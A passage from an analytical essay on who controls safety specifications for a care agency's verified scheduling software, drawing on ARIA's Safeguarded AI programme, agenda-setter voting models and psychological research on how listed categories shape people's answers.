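The first list affects how often this happens, because the world model need only be detailed enough for the specification in use. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a more abstract model can make verification more tractable, at a possible loss of accuracy, so an engineer with a deadline has good reason to leave out whatever the present list doesn't need. For the agency's three harms, it might be enough to describe carers by grade, where a grade covers both training and access to records. The scheduling program would still store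 the carers' names, but the world model would not, and the verifier checks rotas against the world model. The model would then describe twenty-eight mornings with one senior carer the same way as twenty-eight mornings with a different senior carer each time. It could not express even a count of carers, and the daughter's modest proposal would require a new model.

Adding a variable usually takes more work than adding a predicate, because it changes the model that all the existing proofs depend on. Some proofs may still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss sound abstractions, which are, roughly, simpler models that allow for everything a more detailed model can do. If the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one, the guarantee about falls should still hold. It might not if clients in distress fall more often than the old model allowed. Adding distress would then show that the 0.8%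 bound had been wrong about falls as well, which is a reason for every client to want the better model.

Engineers need not define every concept by hand, which could help when a concept is hard to put into symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications that use a neural network as a predicate, so a supplier could train one on examples of distress instead of writing a definition. They also mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. But both the network and the imagined judges would have to work from the model's description of events. If the model recorded only grades, they could not tell twenty-eight carers from one.

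Dobbe and colleagues are therefore right that a given model's features limit which objections people can express. Their claim is weaker when applied to revision, because engineers can build another model. The practical question is how much a new model would cost and who would pay for it.

### ARIA's plan for better tools

Supporters of formal specification can reply that much of this comes from poor tools. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for better ones. It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027, and a revised thesis from May 2026 sets out the current plan.

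The programme changed direction before that revision. It had set out to build AI systems that would check other AI systems' actions against a world model and a specification, and to demonstrate them in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director David Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the machine-learning capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to the general toolkit. It then dropped a planned second round of applications that link software to physical processes and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. In the new thesis, Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason for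 the change: timely international agreement on the original checking scheme had become less likely.

The thesis still includes healthcare delivery as a possible application, but for now the programme will mostly test its tools on secure software, where few people would dispute that a break-in is a harm. That is a good test of proof methods, but we will probably learn less from it about what happens when relatives and managers disagree over whether something belongs on the list of harms.

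The part of the plan most relevant to vocabulary is a common modelling substrate, a mathematical language in which people could express and combine models that now use different notations. A dementia researcher could write a small model of distress and attach it to the scheduler's. A modelling program called CatColab already works this way on a smaller scale, letting users join models through the variables they share (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.6*, 2026). In one example, a model of grass and rabbits connects to a model of rabbits and foxes through the rabbits. ARIA largely funds Topos's British branch, according to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025).

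A model of distress would also need to have something in common with the scheduler's model. If the scheduler's model contained only grades of carer, the two could not be connected through an individual carer. A common language therefore makes it easier to add a variable, but doesn't ensure that the first drafter included anything to connect it to. The language is also unfinished. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, which are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling and specification languages.

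Branching and merging would mainly weaken the default. Programmers keep rival versions of their code in branches and merge the ones they like. ARIA wants the same for world models and specifications, with software that identifies the violated constraint when a merge fails. The families could keep a branch with four categories and test each month's rotas against it. ARIA also plans to preserve abandoned branches, so a rejected category would stay on record for the next family to find. The official list would remain in force until the gatekeeper, whoever has permission to merge, merged the branch.

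The same plan includes incremental checking, so that adding new facts would not force the software to recheck everything. This would reduce the burden of re-verification, at least when a new category leaves most of the model unchanged. It would help less when a new variable changes how the model predicts falls, because the proofs that rely on those predictions would need to be rechecked.

These features are still aims or work in progress. Ink & Switch, a software research laboratory, is building a shared platform called GAIOS for the programme's modelling tools. According to Ink & Switch's *Tenfold*, GAIOS's version control will run on Automerge, an engine that the laboratory already maintains. The laboratory has also made an early prototype of a menu for inviting collaborators and changing their permissions, which an agency would use to set who may edit the list. In its funding pitch on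 Manifund, *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the laboratory concedes that the programme will probably not achieve all its goals. CatColab can now undo and redo changes and show a time-stamped history of edits, but Topos Institute did not announce branching or merging when it released those features.

Elicitation tools could reduce the burden more than anything else in the plan. ARIA wants them to help people state their goals and requirements, including things they know but have never put into words. The daughter might describe a bad morning in plain English and receive a draft predicate, with sample rotas to check it against. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to suggest specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. If such tools cut the cost of a proposal from £2,000 to £10, a single client could expect to gain by acting alone,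 and the collective-action problem would disappear. But the tools would not give the daughter the agency's visit records or settle how much distress is acceptable.

ARIA's 2025 call for developers of these tools shows two further limits. First, ARIA wanted ways to update specifications in light of counterexamples or shortfalls. A rota full of strangers does not violate a specification that omits distress, so a tool that responded only to failed proofs would never flag it. "Shortfalls" could cover a relative's complaint if the designers interpreted the word broadly. Second, ARIA planned to judge the tools by reviews from the programme's other funded teams, who are mostly researchers and engineers and could approve a tool that most families would find baffling. The call allowed up to 30 months of work, with a decision after the first 12 on whether each project should continue.

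Public deliberation would move part of the burden from the families to whoever organises the meetings. The 200 clients would not have to find one another if an organiser recruited some of them and paid the costs. Deliberation could also weaken the default if the agency had to hold it regularly and act on the result. ARIA set aside £3.4 million for research on such social questions and planned a later £1 million phase to evaluate the effects on society. It chose six teams, including one on deliberative specifications and another on combining people's conflicting safety preferences. In the thesis, ARIA hopes for specifications close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which is a demanding test of success. The thesis still lists as an open question which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge after deployment.

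The modellers' choice of whom to consult first will matter as much as the software. ARIA reports that in one of the programme's earlier application projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. These people were a sensible choice because they know how medicines get from factory to pharmacy, but patients who have gone without a drug because of a late delivery might have asked for different variables.

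## What do models of voting say about an agenda that can be amended?

Suppose the families have their evidence, the engineers have a variable for continuity of care, and a panel of clients' relatives will vote on changes to the agency's harm list. The first drafter still has an advantage because the original list stands unless the panel changes it. A gatekeeper may also have an advantage by deciding which changes the panel votes on. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both advantages. Most of these models leave out the difficulty of making a proposal and cover only what happens when people vote for what they want.

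### A gatekeeper who likes the first draft

The agency's first list puts no limit on how many carers a client sees, and a typical client sees twelve in four weeks. The three relatives on the panel would like limits of three, four and five, and all of them would vote to replace twelve with four. But the manager decides what the panel votes on, and she prefers twelve to any lower limit because it makes the rota easiest to fill. She never calls a vote, so the first list stays unchanged.

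This result doesn't depend on who wrote the list. If the manager had written it herself and later lost control of the agenda, the relatives could propose a limit of four, which would beat any other number in a straight vote.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) proves a similar result for public spending. Its agenda setter, for example a school superintendent, wants the largest budget he can get and is the only person who can propose one. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the budget each would like best. If the default budget is already at or above the median voter's ideal, no larger budget can win a majority, so the superintendent proposes nothing, and voters never get to vote on a smaller budget even if most of them want one.

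### One take-it-or-leave-it vote

When the default is below the median voter's ideal, the superintendent makes a proposal. Economists had often assumed that majority voting would then produce the median voter's ideal budget. That assumption is reasonable if rivals compete, since anyone who proposes too much will lose to someone who proposes less. But if only one person can make proposals, voters have to choose between his budget and the default.

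Let the median voter's ideal be $100 million and the default $60 million. Assume that voters dislike a budget in proportion to its distance from their ideal, in either direction, and vote yes when they are indifferent. The median voter will then accept any budget E that satisfies

|E − 100| ≤ |60 − 100| = 40,

so she will accept up to $140 million. Everyone who wants more than she does will accept it too, which makes a majority. If the default is $90 million, she will accept at most $110 million. In general, with a median ideal of m and a default of d below it, the setter can win 2m − d. Each extra million in the default costs him a million.

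These figures depend on the assumption that a budget $40 million too high is exactly as bad as one $40 million too low. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume this, and they prove the weaker result that the approved budget never rises as the default rises towards the median ideal. The decisive voter in their model need not be the median voter. In one of their examples, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

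A poor first draft can therefore help whoever controls the next proposal. Suppose a new manager takes over the agency's agenda and wants each client to have a single regular carer. The relative in the middle wants a limit of four, so she prefers a limit of one, which is three away from her ideal, to a limit of twelve, which is eight away. The manager gets her limit of one, although it is stricter than any of the relatives wanted. If the first list had set a limit of five, the manager could not have got a limit below three.

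This also complicates the idea of letting a harm list lapse every year. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills that would have made agencies justify their programmes' budgets from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because legislators who could not let a programme disappear would have to accept whatever the agency proposed. If the care agency's list lapsed and staff had to plan visits by hand, the relatives might likewise accept almost any new list. The first drafter's list would no longer stay in force by default, but whoever wrote the replacement would have a strong bargaining position, because rejecting it would leave the agency without a list.

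### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal maximum. The maximum started from the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. In many districts it was zero, so rejecting the budget left the schools with no local money. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 base will spend more, because their superintendents can threaten voters with a smaller budget if the proposal fails.

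If this is right, a number from 1916 was still affecting school budgets some sixty years later, but in the opposite direction from what the people who set it probably expected. A frugal district in 1916 left its successors with a low default, which, according to the model, led to higher spending.

Oregon then changed the default. Before 1987, it was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's budget, without an adjustment for inflation. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal 2017) compares the two periods and finds that the safety net sharply limited superintendents' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

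This is good evidence for the setter model, because the state changed the factor that is supposed to matter. However, other changes in Oregon around 1987 could have affected budgets too, and two of the three researchers had devised the model. An earlier study of the state's districts, *If at First You Don't Succeed* by Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, analysed budgets that went back to the voters after a defeat, and its results also supported the theory of agenda control.

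The safety net protected voters from the superintendent by making last year's budget harder to get rid of. A harm list involves the same trade-off. If last year's list stays in force until the panel agrees on a new one, the supplier can't frighten relatives with the prospect of no list, but any omissions also remain until then.

### When the winner becomes the next default

So far the panel has voted once. A revisable list goes through many votes, and each approved version becomes the default for the next. The relatives can correct a bad result later, but the person who makes the proposals also gets more chances.

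*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with four policies, w, x, y and z. Here they are four versions of the agency's harm list. The software supplier makes every proposal but has no vote, and three relatives, Ann, Ben and Cath, decide by majority. Their preferences are as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
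| Supplier | w | x | y | z |
| Ann | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Cath | y | z | w | x |

The first list is z, which the supplier likes least. The panel's majority preferences form a cycle: y beats z, x beats y, w beats x, and z beats w. All three relatives prefer z to w.

If the relatives are short-sighted and vote on each proposal as though it were the last, the supplier can propose y, then x, then w. Ben and Cath vote for y over z, Ann and Ben for x over y, and Ann and Cath for w over x. The panel ends up with w, although it would have voted unanimously for z over w.

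As Ali and colleagues explain, McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when policies differ in several respects, a setter facing short-sighted voters can reach any outcome she likes by choosing the right order of proposals. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the argument to much weaker assumptions about preferences. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, and McKelvey notes that the resulting policy may even be one that everyone likes less than some alternative.

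Feld, Grofman and Miller thought that steering a vote is harder for agenda setters than it sounds. They used the geometry of voters' preferences to show that moving a vote towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the centre.

Voters may also look ahead. Suppose the supplier must announce all her proposals in advance and the relatives can work out where they lead. If she announces y, x and w again, the panel will accept y and then stop, because Ben and Cath know that accepting x would lead to w, and both prefer y to w. Her best plan is to announce x and then y. If the panel refuses x, y will beat z in the second vote. Ann and Ben prefer x to y, so they accept x in the first vote. The supplier gets x, her second choice, but cannot get w.

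In 1984, the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast stated the general rule that a setter with a fixed agenda can get only policies that the default does not cover. One policy covers a second if a majority prefers the first to the second and everything that beats the first also beats the second. In the example, z covers w, because all the relatives prefer z to w, and y, the only list that beats z, also beats w. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), an earlier version of their work, concludes that how people construct an agenda constrains what a majority can choose. Under these rules, the first default limits what later majorities can do.

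### A setter who proposes in real time

Agenda setters rarely have to publish a year's proposals in advance. They can wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next, which Ali and colleagues call real-time agenda control. This gives the setter more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to a plan, and voters know it. Working backwards from the last of three rounds shows which effect is stronger.

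In round three, the supplier proposes her favorite list among those that can beat the default. She proposes y if the default is z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x, and each proposal passes.

In round two, the relatives know what will happen in round three. If the default is still z, the supplier proposes y. Accepting y leads to x in the final round, while keeping z leads to y. Ann and Ben prefer x to y, so the proposal passes and the final result is x. If the default is already y, the supplier proposes x. Accepting x leads to w, while keeping y leads to x. Ann and Cath prefer w to x, so that proposal also passes and the final result is w.

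In round one, the default is z and the supplier proposes y. The relatives can see that accepting y will eventually lead to w, while refusing it will lead to x. Ann and Cath prefer w, so they vote yes. They vote yes again in the next two rounds for the same reason, and the supplier gets her favourite list.

Ann and Cath both prefer z to w, but to keep z by refusing every proposal, they would have to trust each other to refuse until the end. If z survived until round three, Cath would vote for y, which is her favourite and Ann's least favourite. Ann can foresee this, so in round two she would accept a proposal that leads to x. Ali and colleagues suggest that voters might limit the setter's power by forming blocs, but leave open how well this would work.

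The supplier's success depends on a condition called manipulability. A choice is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of policies and no ties in anyone's preferences, a setter with enough rounds can get her favourite policy from any initial default if and only if the choice is manipulable. If it is, she needs at most one round fewer than the number of policies, so three rounds were enough for four lists.

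School budgets do not meet this condition because they vary only in size. Once voters have approved $140 million, the superintendent wants a larger budget and the median voter wants a smaller one, so no other proposal can please them both. More rounds of voting would not change the result, which would still depend on whether the default had been $60 million or $90 million.

When policies can differ in three or more respects, manipulability almost always holds, at least if people judge each policy by its straight-line distance from their ideal. This could apply to a harm list with separate limits for falls, missed doses and distress. The supplier might win one majority by tightening the limit on falls and loosening the one on distress, then use a different majority to make another change. Separate limits would therefore give the supplier more ways to manipulate the outcome. Broad agreement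 among the relatives would not protect them. Ali and colleagues show that the setter can get her ideal even if the voters' ideals are close together and far from hers, although she may need many rounds.

Adding money has a similar effect. If proposals can include payments that the setter distributes as she likes, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. The theorem applies only when no single voter has a veto, so giving a veto to someone who represents the clients with dementia might protect them.

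### Revision with no last round

Defenders of revision can object that three rounds is a strange choice. They have in mind a list that people can always reopen, and that difference matters a great deal.

Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, study a single setter who can keep proposing changes to whatever the voters last approved. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, the setter and two other people divide $10 in whole dollars. The setter has a vote, so she needs only one other person's support. The default gives her $3, the second person $3 and the third person $4. People vote against a proposal only if it makes them worse off.

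If the first approved proposal is final, the setter proposes (7, 3, 0). The second person accepts because she still gets $3, and the third person loses everything.

If the setter can probably come back with another proposal, the second person has to consider what happens once (7, 3, 0) is the default. The setter will then propose (10, 0, 0). The third person already has nothing, so he has no reason to vote against it, and the second person loses her $3. She therefore refuses (7, 3, 0) and any other proposal that leaves the third person with less than $3, because she needs him to have something to lose. The result is (4, 3, 3). Diermeier and Fong conclude that the setter would be better off if she could promise never to reopen the question. Their result depends on the number of possible divisions being finite, which limits how finely the setter can play one voter off against another.

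In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) model a committee in which several people can make proposals and discussion ends only when nobody can or will change the default. They argue that some real committees work like this, and report that the European Union's Council of Ministers takes more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote.

Ali and colleagues apply this kind of open-ended bargaining to their four policies. If the default is x, the supplier proposes w and it passes. If the default is y, she cannot replace it, because the relatives know that accepting x would lead to w, and Ben and Cath prefer y to w. If the default is z, the panel accepts y, which then stays in place. The following table compares the results when the supplier chooses each proposal as she goes along and the relatives look ahead.

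| First list | Result after one round | Result after three rounds | Result with no last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | y |
| z | y | w | y |

The first drafter has no influence over the result when there are three rounds. When there is no final round, she has some influence and the supplier has less power. If Ann drafts first and proposes her favourite, z, the result is y, which she likes least. She would do better to propose w or x, since both lead to w, her second choice.

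Anesi and Seidmann identify a case in which the first default does not matter, even without a deadline. If one policy beats every other in a straight vote, and the winning side in each vote includes somebody who can make proposals, the committee always ends up with that policy, wherever it starts. This is the best support for revision in any of these models. But a list that all the families prefer could still lose to the first draft if the only person who can propose it is a manager who likes the draft.

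Gaining the right to make proposals can leave a person worse off, as one of Anesi and Seidmann's examples shows. A new proposer makes new coalitions possible, and these may overturn a policy she was relying on. Anesi and Seidmann also show that, contrary to what one would expect, requiring a larger majority for changes can leave fewer policies that nobody can dislodge.

### Why a deadline helps the setter

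If the supplier proposes x in the final round, the relatives can be sure that she won't replace it with w, because there is no time left. Without a final round, she can't make that promise, so the relatives treat x as a step towards w and may refuse it. A deadline lets her commit to a proposal, which makes some proposals acceptable that otherwise would not be.

Ali and colleagues prove that extra rounds before a known deadline never make the setter worse off, and that she never does better with endless revision than with a single round. So she has a reason to create a deadline if there isn't one. They suggest she might manufacture a crisis, or tie the question to something that already has a date, such as a limit on government borrowing. She may not need to know the deadline from the beginning. If she is dividing money under majority rule, three rounds' notice is enough.

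The expiry date on a safety certificate is a deadline of this kind. A supplier who controls the proposals could use it to make the final offer she needs. She could bring one list to the last meeting before renewal and tell the panel there is no time to verify another.

An agency that can always amend its list may still face a series of deadlines. The list that applies in January needs a last vote in December, even if the panel can change it again in February. Ali and colleagues think many political decisions have such deadlines because people are choosing a policy for a particular date. If they are right, the relatives can't tell which column of the table they are in from the phrase "open to revision" in the agency's rules. They would need to know how many votes can be held before each list comes into force, and who makes the last proposal.

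Giving someone else the last proposal would move the power but might not spread it. Ali and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which different legislators take turns proposing spending, and the last to propose is effectively a dictator. If Ann made the final proposal about the harm list, she might gain a similar advantage over Ben and Cath.

### From legislatures to harm lists

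In most of these models, lasting power comes from controlling proposals. Writing the first default matters when there is one vote, when the options differ in only one respect, or when revision has no end, but even then the default usually gives way to something the setter prefers. The claim that first drafters keep power therefore assumes that they also control revisions. This may be true of the care agency. If the supplier wrote w as the first list and now makes every proposal, the panel will never change it, and an outsider could easily think this is because the supplier wrote the first list, when it is because the supplier controls the proposals. Having someone else make the proposals, starting from the same list, would test this.

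These results may not apply to a real agency, because the models with the most dramatic results have a single agenda setter, whereas several people may share control of a revision channel. A regulator may also be able to overrule a supplier who decides what the panel votes on. Ali and colleagues leave open what would happen if a committee controlled the agenda.

The setter must also know what the voters want. In the round-by-round example, the relatives must know one another's preferences too, since each vote depends on a prediction about the next. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* finds that when committee members lack this knowledge, a policy that would beat every other may not win, even if nearly everyone likes it best. Ladha and colleagues found no sign that Oregon's superintendents learned about voters' preferences from failed referendums. A supplier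 who knew as little about grieving or exhausted relatives might make proposals that fail. That would weaken her control but not necessarily give the relatives what they want.

The models also treat the list of possible policies as given. The panel can choose y because y is already among the options, and proposing it takes no effort. The models therefore leave out the daughter's burden and probably understate the advantage of the first list.

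The most serious difference is that some people have no vote. In Diermeier and Fong's example, the second person protects the third because she may need his vote later. If he has no vote and any change requires the agreement of the other two, the setter can propose (7, 3, 0). The second person can safely accept, because she can block any later attempt to take her $3. The third person gets nothing, however often the others reconsider. A client with dementia is in the same position if she has no seat on the panel and nobody there to vote for her. Endless revision would help her only if some voters cared about her distress for its own sake.

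## Do people stay with the categories they are first shown?

The voting models assume that the relatives know what they want before they see the agency's harm list. But if the list affects which harms they think of, the first drafter could influence the panel without controlling any proposals. A relative who reads "missed medication, falls, data breaches" might judge the agency on those three and never think to mention the strangers at the door. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied parts of this problem since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, jobs and elections.

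### Numbers and defaults

Anchoring is the influence of the first value people see on their later judgements. The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number unrelated to the United Nations (UN). They said whether the percentage of UN members that are African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on the effect, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

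The effect has held up well. In 2014 Richard Klein and a large international team gave about 5,000 people four estimation problems and again found very strong anchoring. However, two careful replications found no effect from numbers that people saw too briefly to notice. Psychologists disagree about the cause. One traditional explanation is that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes this.

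Anchoring could affect any number in a safety specification. If the agency's first list allows twelve carers in four weeks, relatives who are asked for a better limit might say eight, whereas they would have said four if the list had allowed three. But these experiments concern quantities. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and Helgerth, 2022) combines numerical estimates from 96 anchoring studies. Such estimates do not show whether somebody who sees three categories will fail to think of a fourth.

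People also tend to keep the default, the option that applies if they do nothing, such as a box that a website has already ticked. Defaults are one type of nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves all the options open. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data the same year. They argued that journals had published successful experiments more readily than failures, and when they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04. That average mixes defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, so the dispute doesn't settle how strong defaults are.

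It matters little for the harm list in any case, because a person who dislikes a default in one of these experiments can usually tick a different box, while the daughter can't change the agency's list by herself. Neither the anchoring experiments nor the default experiments test whether people stay with a set of categories.

### A car that will not start

A fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break down a failure into its possible causes, is much closer to a harm list because somebody has to decide which causes get a branch. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

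*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the average answers from an experiment in which college students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided the delays among the causes on a chart. One group saw a chart with six named causes and "all other problems". Two other groups saw charts with only three of the named causes, plus "all other problems".

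| Cause | Full chart (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
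| Correct figure for "all other problems", going by the full chart | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing a cause such as ignition trouble from the chart does not make it less likely. In the middle column, "all other problems" should therefore have gained the 39 percentage points that had belonged to the three missing causes and risen to 46.8%. It gained only about six points, reaching 14.0%, and the students gave the other points to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. In the last column, about 15 of the 53 points from the missing causes went to "all other problems".

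The students had been told in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover everything. A relative whose form ends with a box for other concerns is in roughly the same position. She knows that the list is incomplete but may still badly underestimate how much is missing. A second study should worry a regulator more, because people who saw a shortened chart also thought the car was less likely to fail to start in the first place. If harm lists work the same way, a shorter list could make the scheduler seem safer.

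Expertise reduced the error but did not remove it. Slovic and colleagues also tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average, and describe them as almost as insensitive to omissions as the students. Thirteen mechanics saw the full chart, and sixteen saw the one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The second group assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", when the correct figure was 44.1%. The description seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", against 16% for students with the same chart. These groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also finds that people who know more about a subject still make the error, though a smaller one. An experienced care inspector would probably be better than a software engineer at judging what the agency's list omits, but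 would still overestimate how complete it is.

How the drafter divides up the harms also matters. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two, people thought the problem was more important. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects. A drafter who splits "missed medication" into "missed doses" and "late doses" could therefore unintentionally make medication look like a bigger part of the agency's work.

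### Why the missing branches disappear

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the low share given to "all other problems". The first is availability, the tendency to judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily. Nothing on the shortened chart reminds people of ignition faults. The second is ambiguity about where a named branch ends. People might count a loose cable under "battery" when the chart's designer had put it elsewhere. The third is credibility, meaning that people assume whoever made the chart would have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately recorded which causes people could generate, to isolate the effect of availability.

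The explanations call for different remedies. If relatives can't think of missing harms, the agency could show them examples from other agencies. Clearer definitions would help if relatives are reporting distress as "falls" or "medication". If they trust the list because it looks official, the agency could tell them that two managers and a programmer wrote it in an afternoon.

Availability may also affect the drafters. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people die from each of 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate undramatic ones that kill one person at a time. Drafters who think like this will list a fall before they list months of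 unease about strangers. Relatives who check the list may think the same way, and so struggle to notice what it left out.

Another explanation does involve anchoring, though in an extended sense. Decision researchers have found that when people divide probability among categories, they seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little. An equal share is about 14% on a chart with seven entries and 25% on a chart with four. In the car experiment, people gave "all other problems" a little over half of an equal share on the full chart and the first shortened one, but nearly a full equal share on the other shortened chart, so this explanation fits only loosely. If it is right, the length of a list acts as an anchor even when the list contains no numbers. The same research found that knowledge of the subject reduces the bias, but that leading experts in decision analysis are still susceptible.

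Adding the missing branches might largely correct the error, because it comes from what people don't see. In the table, students who saw the full chart attributed 39% of the failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. But they saw the full chart from the start, so the experiment doesn't establish whether adding branches later would work. A better test would show people the short chart, let them answer, then add the missing branches and ask again. If they still attributed well above 26.4% of the failures to the battery, the first chart would still be influencing them after its revision.

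### Answers with and without a list

The students divided failures among causes that someone else had chosen. Survey researchers have studied the question more directly by asking some people to choose from a list and others to answer in their own words.

Matthew Salganik's *Wiki surveys*, part of a textbook on social research, describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. The closed version of the question listed five choices: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The open version let people answer in their own words. Nearly 60% of the answers to the open version fell outside the five categories, while almost everyone who saw the list chose something from it.

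The respondents with the list may have described themselves accurately. Someone who would have said "nice colleagues" may also care about income and choose it readily from a card. But a researcher with only the results of the closed question would have concluded that the five categories covered what people want from work. A survey of the care agency's clients that asked only about medication, falls and data could mislead managers in the same way as the incident log.

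Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a stricter test, in which people could go beyond the list. Just after the 2008 American presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Some voters heard five issues but could volunteer another, and only 8% did. Among voters asked without a list, 43% named an issue that was not among the five. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about four-fifths of the people who would have named something else chose a listed issue instead. The economy gained the most. When it was listed, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who volunteered it without a list. Pew randomised the order of the five issues, so the economy's lead was not the result of always being listed first.

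This is the best evidence here that people stay with the categories they are shown. These voters had an open channel and could use it by saying a few words, without gathering evidence or persuading a committee. So the burden the daughter faces can't explain the difference, although politeness or haste on the telephone might.

Open questions are not better for every purpose. Schuman and Presser concluded in their book, as quoted by the publisher Rosenfeld Media, that their results did not strongly support the superiority of open questions, but that "total elimination of open questions from survey research would be a serious mistake". Open and closed versions often rank the main answers similarly. More people give no answer to open questions, which matters if the agency wants to hear from exhausted relatives. Open questions also take longer to analyse, because someone has to sort the replies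 into categories, and that person has some of the power that a drafter would have had.

The agency could improve its form with little effort by asking relatives to describe a bad week before it shows them the list. Pew Research Center warns that people are much more likely to mention ideas in answer to an open question if closed questions have already raised them. A form that asks about falls, tablets and data before "Is there anything else?" will therefore tend to get more answers about those three things. Researchers sometimes run a whole pilot survey with open questions and build the closed list from the most common answers.

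The wording of a category can matter as much as whether it appears. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy against 34% for foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" for the other half, 52% chose the war on terrorism and 33% chose domestic policy. The narrower category attracted more people than the broad one that contains it, presumably because it brought something vivid to mind. An agency that adds "reduced client wellbeing" to its list may hear little about changing carers, but may hear a great deal if the entry reads "being washed by someone you have never met".

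Pew advises offering at most four or five answers in many surveys, especially by telephone, because people struggle to remember more. On paper or a screen, people tend to choose items near the top. If the agency adds each new category at the bottom, the first drafter's three harms will keep the advantage of being at the top. Shuffling the entries would fix this.

### Lists that respondents can extend

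In all these surveys the researchers' list stayed the same however people answered. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, built a website where respondents could add to it. New York's Mayor's Office used the site in October 2010 to collect ideas for the city's sustainability plan. Its staff wrote the first 25 ideas, such as teaching children about green issues at school. The site showed visitors pairs of ideas for as long as they wanted to continue, and asked which idea in each pair was better for creating "a greener, greater New York City". Visitors could add their own ideas at any point, and later visitors also voted on those the office approved.

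Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes, and the list grew from 25 ideas to 269. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from users. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran a similar survey on the most important action to take in education. Its list grew from 60 ideas to 285 in one month, and seven of the top ten came from users.

A late idea usually has a disadvantage because it has missed all the earlier votes. Salganik and Levy wrote rules to compensate. If n is the number of votes that a pair of ideas has already received, the chance that the site shows this pair is roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1), up to a cap. A pair with no votes is then about ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine, so new ideas catch up. The score on the website is also neutral towards newcomers. An idea with w wins and l losses scores

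100 × (w + 1) / (w + l + 2),

which gives 50 to an idea that nobody has voted on yet. Three wins and one loss bring it to about 67. An idea from the Mayor's Office starts at 50 as well. (For the published rankings, Salganik and Levy used a fuller statistical model, which gave very similar scores.)

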